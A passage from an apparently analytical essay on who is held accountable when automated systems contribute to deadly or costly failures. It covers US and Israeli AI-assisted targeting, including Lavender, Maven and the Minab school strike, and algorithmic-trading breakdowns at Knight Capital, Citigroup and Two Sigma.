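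Austin asked McKenzie and General Richard Clarke, the head of Special Operations Command, to recommend whether anyone should be punished. McKenzie had already declared himself fully responsible in September 2021. Neither general recommended punishment, and on 13 December the Pentagon announced that Austin had accepted their advice. McKenzie retired the following spring at the normal end of his posting.

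"Aggregate process breakdown" is a military term for the problem of many hands, and here no machine had made a decision. But the number of hands alone can't explain why nobody was punished in 2021, because Uruzgan also involved a drone crew, analysts and two command posts, and McChrystal punished six people. One difference is that officers in Uruzgan had broken a specific duty by delaying their report. Another may be political. In 2010 McChrystal needed the Afghan president's cooperation and briefed him personally on the findings, whereas by December 2021 the Afghan government had fallen.

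It is also unclear whether distance protected anyone from punishment. In October 2015 a gunship with its crew on board attacked a hospital in Kunduz, killing at least 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people, including a general, and prosecuted none. That was more discipline than followed the Kabul strike, and it reached a higher rank than in Uruzgan. However, the hospital's staff had given the Americans its coordinates in advance, which made the mistake harder to excuse.

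Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, attributes both the Kunduz and Kabul strikes to confirmation bias, the habit of reading ambiguous information as support for what one already believes. People who make such a mistake don't act wilfully, so there is usually no war crime and therefore no command responsibility, which helps explain the lack of prosecutions.

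### The civilian-casualty files

The leniency in the Kabul case does not appear to have been unusual. Five days after the Pentagon closed the case, the New York Times published more than 1,300 internal military assessments of reported civilian deaths from the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, mostly between 2014 and 2018. The military had judged a little over 200 of the reports credible. None of the assessments included a finding of wrongdoing or any disciplinary action.

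The reviewers rarely investigated thoroughly. They visited the site of the strike in one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two. Mostly they compared an allegation with the military's own flight logs and video, so if a crew had missed a family in a building, the reviewers were likely to miss them too.

In these 1,300 assessments, the military mainly examined whether civilians had probably died, so they shouldn't be counted as acquittals. A commander could order a fuller investigation afterwards, and its results might be filed separately. But nobody can be punished until someone examines who was at fault, and the military seldom did. The campaign used conventional jets as well as drones, so this wasn't limited to remote crews. If a future campaign run with AI kills hundreds of civilians and no officer is punished, that alone will not show that AI reduced accountability.

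### Who approves a strike

Commanders approved strikes in war zones such as Afghanistan. For strikes elsewhere, such as in Yemen and Somalia, three presidents wrote rules that moved the decision up and down the hierarchy.

| Policy | Who approved a strike | Protection for civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | The head of the agency involved if senior officials agreed; the president if they disagreed or the target was American | Near certainty that no civilian would be killed or injured |
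| Trump, 2017 | Commanders, within a plan for each country that the president had approved | Near certainty by default, but a lower standard for adult men in some plans |
| Biden, 2022 | The president, who generally had to approve each person on the target list | Near certainty again |

Biden's rules left exceptions for self-defence, and in 2025 Trump loosened the limits again and returned more of the choice to commanders.

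A president who personally approves targets gives up some deniability and should in principle attract more of the blame, but Obama faced few consequences for drone strikes. He approved the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American who recruited for al-Qaeda, in Yemen in 2011. Awlaki's father sued senior officials over that strike and another that killed Awlaki's 16-year-old son, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2014. In January 2015, a strike in Pakistan near the Afghan border killed two hostages, Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto. The White House said Obama had not specifically approved it, but he took full responsibility on television. No official resigned. In a Pew survey the month after his statement, 58% of Americans approved of drone strikes.

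A president who approves an operation can still blame his generals for it. Trump approved a raid in Yemen in January 2017 that killed a Navy SEAL, Ryan Owens, and several civilians. He later told an interviewer that the generals had wanted to do the raid, and that "they lost Ryan". Criminal liability has become even less likely since 2024, when the Supreme Court gave former presidents absolute immunity for acts within their core constitutional powers and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Moving approval to the White House may make officials more careful before a strike, which is a good reason to do it, but there is little sign that it makes the president face consequences for a bad one.

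### The boat strike of 2 September 2025

On 2 September 2025, US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs. Two men survived and climbed onto the overturned hull. About 45 minutes later, a second strike killed them, bringing the death toll to 11.

The aircraft was a crewed plane rather than a drone, with civilian-style paint and munitions hidden inside the fuselage, according to officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. plane used in boat strike was made to look like civilian* (2026). Some lawyers called this perfidy, the war crime of posing as a civilian to kill, while *Perfidious planes?* (2026) argued that the newspapers had misunderstood the law and left out relevant facts. Later boat strikes used recognisably military aircraft, including Reaper drones, RNZ reports. But the argument over who was responsible for the two survivors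 had little to do with the aircraft.

In late November 2025 the Washington Post reported that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had given a spoken order to kill everybody on board. Hegseth called the story "fake news". Trump said he would not have wanted a second strike. Mitchell (2025) reports that on 1 December the White House said Hegseth had authorised Admiral Frank Bradley to conduct the strikes and Bradley had acted within his authority. The next day Hegseth said he had watched the first strike live but "didn't stick around", and had learned of the second a couple of hours later. He added that Bradley "made the correct decision", according to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth didn't 'stick around' to see Bradley carry out second boat strike* (2025). PBS's *Navy admiral tells lawmakers there was no 'kill all' order from Hegseth* (2025) reports that Bradley told lawmakers on 4 December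 there had been no "kill them all" order.

Hegseth defended the second strike but said that an admiral had made the decision and that he himself had been in another meeting. A leader who lets a machine choose targets can also say that they did not make the decision, but Hegseth could say so without a machine because he had delegated authority to a subordinate and was busy elsewhere.

Bradley in turn asked his top legal adviser whether a second strike would be lawful, and he told lawmakers that she said yes (Turse, 2025, *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly*). He argued that the men remained lawful targets because drugs might have survived the first strike and they might have radioed for help. Many military lawyers disagree, since the law of war protects the shipwrecked, and many reject the claim that the United States is at war with drug traffickers.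 But taking legal advice helped Bradley politically. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, argued that the country should support officers who act on senior legal advice.

Wicker said in December 2025 that he had seen "no evidence of war crimes", and his House counterpart, Mike Rogers, closed a parallel inquiry, according to the Daily Herald's *GOP signals end to probes into military's killing of boat strike survivors*. Democrats objected that the Pentagon had not handed over Hegseth's orders or the lawyer's written opinion. Those two documents were the most likely to settle the central question of who decided what, so the inquiries wound down without an answer. By then Bradley had risen to lead all US special operations forces. Admiral Alvin Holsey, head of the regional command, left after being "asked to retire on good terms" by the Pentagon, an official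 told ABC News. There is no evidence that this was punishment for the survivors' deaths.

In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general opened a review of whether the military had followed its six-phase targeting procedure in the boat strikes (DoW Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle*, 2026). The review will not examine whether the strikes were legal, according to Newsday (2026). In August, the Pentagon sent Congress its civilian-casualty report for 2025, which counted no civilians killed in any boat strike, officials told The Intercept (*Total Whitewash*, 2026). If everyone on the boats is defined as a combatant, there is no civilian harm for anyone to answer for.

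By November 2026 the strikes had killed at least 240 people. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, filed eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth, one for extrajudicial killings. Hegseth replied that each of his military operations was lawful, "ordered by the commander-in-chief, then ordered by myself" (Roza, 2026, *Hegseth calls boat strikes 'lawful' and 'successful' after calls for impeachment*). He willingly took responsibility for the campaign as a whole, which is easier than taking responsibility for the decision to kill two men on a wreck. The House stopped the impeachment effort by voting 211 to 204 to send the articles to a committee (Kime, 2026, *House Republicans sidestep effort to impeach Hegseth*).

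Another inquiry may follow. Raw Story's *'Ugly fight' looms as Dems vow to rip open Hegseth's deadly secret* (2026) reports that Adam Smith, the Democrat in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, said he would call in the people who made decisions about the campaign. Ceder's *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (2026) reports that another strike killed six people on 30 November.

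## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and the Minab school strike

In Uruzgan and Kabul, people picked each target while watching video of it. A military that wants to strike a thousand places in a day can't choose targets that way. It needs long lists, and armies increasingly use software to build them, rank the targets and match each one to a weapon. An officer still approves the strikes, so the software counts as a decision-support system, and an army can argue, as UnitedHealth did, that a person made the final decision.

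### From data to a target list

Such a system starts with intelligence, including satellite images, intercepted calls, phone locations and informants' reports. The software links items about the same building or person, compares the result with known targets and gives that building or person a score. Those scoring above a cut-off go on the target list. Other programs may suggest a weapon for each entry and estimate how many civilians are nearby. Reviewers check the entries, an officer approves them, and the coordinates go to an aircraft or a ship.

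The officers who approve individual strikes rarely set the rules they work under. Their superiors decide where the cut-off lies, how many civilian deaths are acceptable for each kind of target, how many targets to strike per day and how long a reviewer may spend on each.

A hypothetical example shows how much the cut-off matters. Suppose that with a cut-off of 90 out of 100, the software lists 5,000 men as fighters, 250 of whom are civilians. A general who is running out of targets lowers the cut-off to 70, and the list grows to 20,000 men, 3,000 of whom are civilians. With the same software, the error rate has risen from 5% to 15%, and there are twelve times as many civilians on the list.

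The general didn't choose any of those 3,000 men and will probably never hear their names. But he made one decision, on a known date, that an investigator can describe in a sentence. That ought to make it easier to hold him accountable than to hold accountable a commander who had to interpret a confused radio conversation.

### Lavender and Gospel

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israeli military bombed Gaza at a pace that human analysts alone could hardly have sustained. Reporters at +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call interviewed Israeli intelligence officers about the software involved. One system, Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. Another, Lavender, scored people by how likely they were to be militants, and the officers said it marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects early in the war.

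According to the April 2024 report on Lavender, the army had checked a sample of the system's choices by hand and found about 10% of them wrong before it approved wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. Officers also said that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander.

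If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Reviewing all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, or a week's work for five people. At an hour each, it would take 37,000 hours. So if the officers described the short reviews correctly, they resulted from a decision about staffing and pace that no reviewer could have made.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently check each target and that officers weigh the expected civilian harm before each strike. If so, the analysts and the approving officers bear the responsibility. But according to the intelligence officers, the checks were close to a formality, and the people who set the rules had more influence over who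 died.

The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Israel's military leadership had set at least one of those rules, in an order on 7 October 2023 allowing mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack that day but said it followed the law.

No Israeli commander is publicly known to have lost a post or faced charges for relying on such a list. The military can punish senior officers quickly when it wants to. In April 2024, drone strikes killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers, most of them foreigners. Within days the army dismissed a colonel and a major and reprimanded three commanders, including the general in charge of the southern front. When the ICC issued warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister that November, the accusations centred on starvation and blocked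 aid and did not depend on targeting software.

### A school with a military label

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). Other Iranian officials gave totals of 175 or more.

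The school building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door. The New York Times (2026) found that it had been fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images showed three new public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps the armed forces develop targets, still labelled the building as military when it sent its data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used the data to create the strike coordinates. They are supposed to check old data against recent images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, but people sometimes skip that step in the opening days of a war.

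The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst recorded the change in 2019, in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Other people reviewed the site several times after that, but nobody corrected the database. It dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Congress's auditors had pointed out long-standing problems with the database in 2020.

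In February 2026, commanders still had a chance to catch the mistake by ordering target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone ordered it. A person familiar with the strike told The Washington Post (2026) that there was at first "some confusion on why it was on the target list".

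The most damaging evidence against senior officers appeared in July. CNN's sources said that senior commanders had, for "expediency", bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The warnings were inside the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

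If that is true, the commanders trusted the system's targets but ignored its alerts to check them, which automation bias doesn't explain very well. The alerts also weaken any claim that nobody could have known, especially if the platform recorded who dismissed them. A defence lawyer would answer that an alert about old data doesn't identify a building as a school. In the war in Syria, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old, so the same alert may have appeared on hundreds of valid targets.

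### Maven and a thousand targets

The argument centres on the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program, so staff can plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that Maven can suggest targets, help rank them and propose munitions. It also uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

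American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets that day, but the New York Times reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets and only helps intelligence officers find points of interest.

The Minab base was probably on a target list long before anyone used Claude. Albergotti's sources describe it as a deliberate target, meaning one planners choose in advance, and think it came from a list Central Command had compiled over decades. Military lawyers review that list. In the last day or two before a strike, reviewers look at each target again, and if something seems odd, they can have software compare new and old images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison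 for the Minab base.

According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are old, and they don't explain the Minab strike, where the difficulty was knowing what a plainly visible building was now used for.

It is more plausible that the software contributed by speeding up targeting. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, and Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that reviewers have an "exceedingly small" window to check them. But if each target took half an hour to check, 50 people could check a thousand in ten hours, and the administration had spent weeks planning the war. There may be no time to check targets that move, but the strike on a building that had been on file for years could have waited until someone looked at a recent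 photograph.

### The people who might have checked

The Pentagon used to employ more people to prevent this kind of mistake. It hired about 166 after a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, Crootof notes. In 2023 it opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Under Hegseth, the centre shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* reports. Central Command's own team fell from ten people to one. The department also abandoned a database for tracking civilian harm.

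The centre meanwhile worked on an AI assistant that cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97% in an Army exercise. It also helped develop a tool in Maven that shows commanders where civilians are, which one defence official called a "better layer of protection". So the Pentagon had some interest in using AI to protect civilians, but far fewer people left to act on the results.

It's hard to show that the cuts caused the strike. Nobody corrected the wrong label in 2023 or 2024, when the centre was growing. A full team might have compared the target list with a map of schools in the weeks before the war, or might have been too busy with other work.

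The staff cuts had a clearer effect on what happened after the strike. Two defence officials said the centre's remaining staff cannot investigate major incidents such as Minab. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told senators that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation" for 13,629 munitions, according to The Intercept. The monitoring group Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. That month the Pentagon's inspector general described the department's civilian-protection work as largely "inactive". Cutting the staff who record mistakes lets leaders deny knowing about the mistakes those staff would have found, whether or not the military uses AI.

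### People, process or overreliance

Three explanations of the strike have circulated since March 2026. One is human error. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing, say analysts either missed changes in the images and public evidence of a school or failed to enter the school in the database. An internet search would have found the school, so AI might well have caught the error. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause.

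Crootof thinks the problem is a badly designed process for choosing targets, which the argument about AI misses. Bad data produces bad strikes with or without software, and AI produces them faster. A human reviewer doesn't solve this, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. Her example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's computer system had marked the airliner with a fighter's icon, and the crew believed it despite contradictory data.

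In September 2026 Bloomberg described the Pentagon's unreleased review of the Minab strike. Officials involved in the review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and an overreliance on AI. Their account contradicts that of officials who played down technology's role in March, though those officials spoke less than two weeks after the strike, when the inquiry had barely begun.

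| Explanation | Commanders | Defence secretary | Defense Intelligence Agency | Palantir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, not AI (Albergotti's sources) | At fault if they skipped checks | Mostly protected, since the mistake began years before he took office | Most exposed | Cleared |
| The Pentagon's process (Crootof) | At fault for running hurried reviews | Most exposed, because he removed safeguards | At fault for disconnected databases | A poor safeguard, since it profits from sales |
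| Overreliance on AI (the investigators, per Bloomberg) | Most exposed, because they decided how much to check | Exposed if he pressed them to use AI faster | Still at fault for the old label | Exposed if the design discouraged checking |

These explanations are more compatible than the headlines suggest. The old label explains why the school was on the list, and hurried reliance on software may explain why nobody removed it. But each explanation draws attention to different people.

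Blaming "humans, not AI" comes close to blaming nobody, despite sounding like a demand for accountability, because it spreads the blame across thousands of analysts working over more than a decade. It also leaves out the generals. "Overreliance on AI" implies that someone chose to rely on it, so it is less of an excuse than it sounds. Hegseth had announced an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026, and less than two weeks into the war Cooper praised AI tools for helping leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". If the review shows that officers skipped checks because leaders pressed them to use AI and decide faster, those leaders share responsibility.

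Crootof's explanation is the most convincing because it accounts for both the 2019 note and the rush in February. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Maven project, has been one of the main advocates of military AI, but he agrees about the duty to check. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Hegseth inherited the database, but the staffing cuts were made during his tenure.

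### The supplier's defence

Palantir has a strong defence on the data, because a software company isn't responsible for what its customers enter. If CNN's sources are right, a government agency supplied the label, Central Command supplied the coordinates, and commanders decided to skip checks.

The defence is weaker on design. A supplier decides how prominently an alert appears and whether an officer can dismiss a hundred alerts with one click. If Maven made old data look current, Palantir contributed to the mistake, but the alerts that CNN described suggest it did not. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and therefore don't get them. That puts some of the responsibility for the design on the customer.

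The victims' families have little hope of recovering money from a supplier because, as Crootof explains, military contractors are indemnified against product liability. ICRC's *Contemporary accomplices* (2026) raises the question of whether providers of AI targeting systems could be criminally liable under the Rome Statute. The ICC tries individuals, not companies, and the statute's rule on aiding a crime covers only people who help "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An executive who sells software for profit, without wanting anyone to commit a war crime, would usually fall outside that rule.

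Suppliers can also make it harder for leaders to plead ignorance by warning them about a system's limits. Shortly before the war, Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company's defence model a supply chain risk, which Crootof considers a punishment. The warning was about autonomous weapons, not target lists, so it proves little about Minab. But an investigator in a later case would look for a written warning from a supplier, and other companies may now hesitate to send one.

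### The unreleased inquiry

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. By 11 March, the military had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible. The Pentagon assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command but has not named him. Lawmakers say he submitted a first version in April.

He submitted it to Central Command, whose own officers had created the coordinates, and it stayed there for months. Cohen's sources added that commanders had not ordered the standard third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts review all the available intelligence. A US official replied that the independent inquiry replaced that stage and that the delay came from errors going back years. The caution may also stem from what happened in 2025, when the Defense Intelligence Agency did the same kind of assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and contradicted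 the president's claim that they had destroyed the programme. Its director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. He is the only agency head in this account to have lost a post, and he lost it before the school was hit.

Congress has asked for the report repeatedly. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a clause in its annual defence bill that would withhold 75% of Hegseth's travel budget until he hands over the unredacted inquiry and videos of the boat strikes, according to The Washington Times (2026). In a letter of 13 July (U.S. Senate, 2026), 25 senators demanded the full inquiry, a public version, a plan to prevent a repeat and a briefing within a week. On 24 July, Kaine (2026) asked Hegseth why the school had stayed on the list after the analyst's warning, and who else had to sign off the report.

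The administration has not sounded eager to punish anyone. Asked in June whether he would hold anyone accountable, Trump replied, "Mistakes are made; war is nasty," as Reader Supported News' *Pentagon* reports. In July he told Fox News, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the report had been almost finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the midterm elections of 3 November. On 26 November, after the elections, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. The Pentagon has announced no discipline.

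After nine months without a punishment, it is too soon to tell whether anyone will face one. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA used outdated maps and mistook it for an arms agency. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that year that "database maintenance" had suffered because his staff were spread thin. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others in April 2000, eleven months after the bombing. After the Vincennes disaster, the Navy punished nobody, and the ship's captain later received a medal for his service in command. Belgrade is the closer precedent because the mistake was so similar, and it suggests that any punishment for Minab will reach the intelligence staff who maintained the label before the commanders who used it.

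The legal arguments have moved faster than the inquiry. Anzalone (2026) recounts in *UN Report* that in September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission held that the failure to update the target database "went beyond mere negligence". The State Department rejected the report as not credible. Rona (2026) thought the mission could have said more to make a convincing case, in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*.

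Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) makes the more modest claim that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. A state can breach this duty under the law of war without any individual committing a crime, so the United States might owe reparations even if no officer is convicted. To convict an officer, a prosecutor would need to show what that officer knew about the building or the alerts. Command responsibility would also require that a subordinate had committed a crime. The ICC is unlikely to hear such a case because neither Iran nor the United States is a member.

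*The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, by the legal scholars Diane Marie Amann and Tom Dannenbaum (2026), was published on 17 November and examines whether the available evidence shows a breach of the law of war. *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026), published the next day, examines American accountability for the strike. The Pentagon's report would help with both questions, since it should identify who saw the alerts and who decided to go ahead.

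## Algorithmic trading: Knight Capital, Citigroup and Two Sigma

Financial regulators, unlike the Pentagon with its Minab report, usually publish their findings when they fine a trading firm. The findings often include the minute each warning arrived, so it is easier to establish who knew what before an automated system failed. Trading software also has more autonomy than a targeting system like Maven. It can send thousands of orders in a second, and people decide only what it may trade, how much, and what will stop it.

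### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital, a brokerage in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August the New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders. To let its customers take part, Knight had written new code for its router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller pieces and sends them to exchanges.

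The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, later traced the failure back nine years. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013) describes how Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the router's servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more pieces of an order once the customer had all the shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. Knight intended its new 2012 code to replace Power Peg, and the programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on.

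Starting on 27 July, a technician copied the new code onto the servers in stages but missed one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. On the missed server, the flag still switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them as they came in.

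After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, while the eighth bought and sold without stopping. In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Senior staff could see a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected that limit to the router, and the monitoring screen didn't display limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The technology team tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers started running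 Power Peg too. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

The responsibility gap Matthias described does not arise here, because the router did not learn anything and people could have controlled it. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Knight had an earlier, smaller accident in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without asking which other systems might send unwanted orders.

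### The firm and its chief executive

Knight's share price fell by about 75% in two days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013), the firm survived on $400 million from private-equity firms and other brokerages. It then merged with Getco, a high-speed trading firm from Chicago. Thomas Joyce, who had run Knight since 2002, resigned as executive chairman of the merged company on 3 July 2013, two days after the merger. His successor as chief executive praised him for always putting clients first.

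That October, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of what it had already lost, and to hire an independent consultant. It did not admit or deny the SEC's findings. Shareholders also sued Knight and certain senior executives, accusing them of making misleading statements about the firm's risk controls. The case settled for $13 million in 2015, according to *Knight Capital Group, Inc*, a page by Saxena White, the law firm that represented the shareholders. The fall in the share price had cost shareholders more than $750 million. The executives probably paid little of the settlement themselves, as is usual in civil cases.

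The SEC charged only the brokerage and focused on its missing procedures. It did not name the technician, who might have become the moral crumple zone in one of Elish's cases.

Oswald Grübel, chief executive of the Swiss bank UBS, left much sooner than Joyce after a trading disaster that involved no software fault. In September 2011 UBS discovered that Kweku Adoboli, a trader in London, had lost about $2 billion on unauthorised bets, and Grübel resigned within about ten days. Joyce stayed for eleven months after a loss that nearly destroyed his firm. Leaders may be more likely to keep their jobs after a software fault than after an employee's dishonesty, but two cases are too few to show that. Joyce had also found rescue money within days, and his board may have wanted him there for the merger.

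### A signature every year

Knight was already subject to a rule that should have prevented the loss, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in November 2010. It covers brokers that trade directly on exchanges or let customers do so through them. Before the rule, some of those customers' computers had been sending orders with no checks by the broker.

The rule has three main parts:

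- Before an order reaches the market, automatic controls must block it if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if it looks like a mistake.
- At least once a year, the broker must review whether its controls work, and document the review.
- Every year, the chief executive must certify that the controls and procedures comply with the rule and that the review took place.

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that the certificate should ensure that senior managers review the controls regularly and document their reviews. The broker keeps the certificate on file for the SEC's examiners. One commenter objected that suitable systems would cost a company more than $2 million a year. Knight Capital lost far more than that in its August 2012 trading failure.

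The SEC (2013) announced that Knight's was the first case it had brought under the rule. The chief executive had signed the brokerage's certificate in March 2012. It stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when it should have stated that the controls and procedures did comply. A firm can have a process for complying and still fail to comply, so the SEC counted the wording as a violation by the firm. But it accepted that the drafting error was unintentional, that the chief executive hadn't noticed it, and that he believed he was certifying compliance.

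The correct wording might have left him worse off, because he would then have signed a statement that was false.

Before signing, he had received a report with certificates from eight senior employees, all of whom believed that Knight complied. He also knew that staff were still revising the written description of the firm's controls, which might have led him to ask questions. But a chief executive with eight assurances from the people responsible can argue that he took reasonable care. The eight could point to the firm's reviews, which had never covered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The rule was designed to make one person responsible, but nine people signed, and signing exposed none of them to a penalty from the SEC.

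The SEC didn't need to prove that the chief executive knew about the faults. Under the Securities Exchange Act, it can bring a case against anyone whose act or omission causes a firm's violation, if they "knew or should have known" that it would contribute. The SEC used this standard, a form of constructive knowledge, in 2014 against two executives at Wedbush Securities, a Los Angeles brokerage. The SEC's head of enforcement said Wedbush had given thousands of overseas traders access to US markets without appropriate safeguards.

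Jeffrey Bell, an executive vice president, knew what the rule required and, in the SEC's view, should have known that Wedbush's controls fell short. Exchanges had sent Christina Fillhart, a senior vice president, inquiries about possible violations. Both settled without admitting or denying the findings and together paid just over $85,000, while Wedbush admitted wrongdoing and paid $2.44 million, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Fines Wedbush $2.4M in Market Access Case* (2014). The SEC can therefore penalize individuals under the rule, but it penalized these two over the business they supervised, and the sums were small.

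### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the units field instead of the value field, and created a basket worth $444 billion.

The order system produced 711 alerts in a single pop-up window, which showed only the first 18 lines unless the trader scrolled down. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The other 646 were soft blocks, which can be overridden, and the trader dismissed them without reading them all. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of Citigroup's two British regulators, found that the firm's controls stopped $255 billion of the basket and let the other $189 billion through to a trading algorithm.

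The trader noticed and cancelled the order about 15 minutes after entering it, by which time the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe. Two teams should have noticed before the trader did. One used software that had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts. The other was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not react to 284 alerts about oversized orders.

The trader made the typing error and dismissed the warnings, but shares the blame with whoever designed a window that let a trader dismiss hundreds of warnings at once, and whoever decided which orders the system would refuse. Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on the total value of a basket, but the London desk did not. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) calls such a block the primary control for preventing this kind of typing error.

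Citigroup's executives could not plausibly deny that the firm had been warned. The Prudential Regulation Authority, its other British regulator, had repeatedly criticised its trading controls since 2018. Internal auditors had also found weaknesses, and a badly handled order in May 2018 had cost $2.7 million. The executives' better argument is that the firm was fixing the problems. The regulator accepted that Citigroup had dealt with a significant majority of the issues in the internal reports by the end of May 2022, although Citigroup evidently hadn't added the block that mattered most.

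The two regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority's share was £33.88 million, reduced from £48.4 million because the firm settled early. Neither regulator announced a penalty against an executive alongside the fines, even though UK rules already made named executives personally accountable for defined areas of a firm.

### Two Sigma and its researcher

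At Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund that trades on the forecasts of computer models, the harm was allegedly deliberate. The SEC found that employees had recognised by March 2019 that too many people could change the settings of models already trading clients' money. Two Sigma did not fix this until August 2023. After repaying clients $165 million, it agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings.

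In September 2025 prosecutors announced charges against Jian Wu, a former Two Sigma researcher. They accuse him of raising his own pay by secretly altering models to make their returns look higher than they were. In a parallel lawsuit, the SEC says the fraud ran from November 2021 to August 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). If those dates are right, Two Sigma had known about the weakness for more than two and a half years before Wu exploited it.

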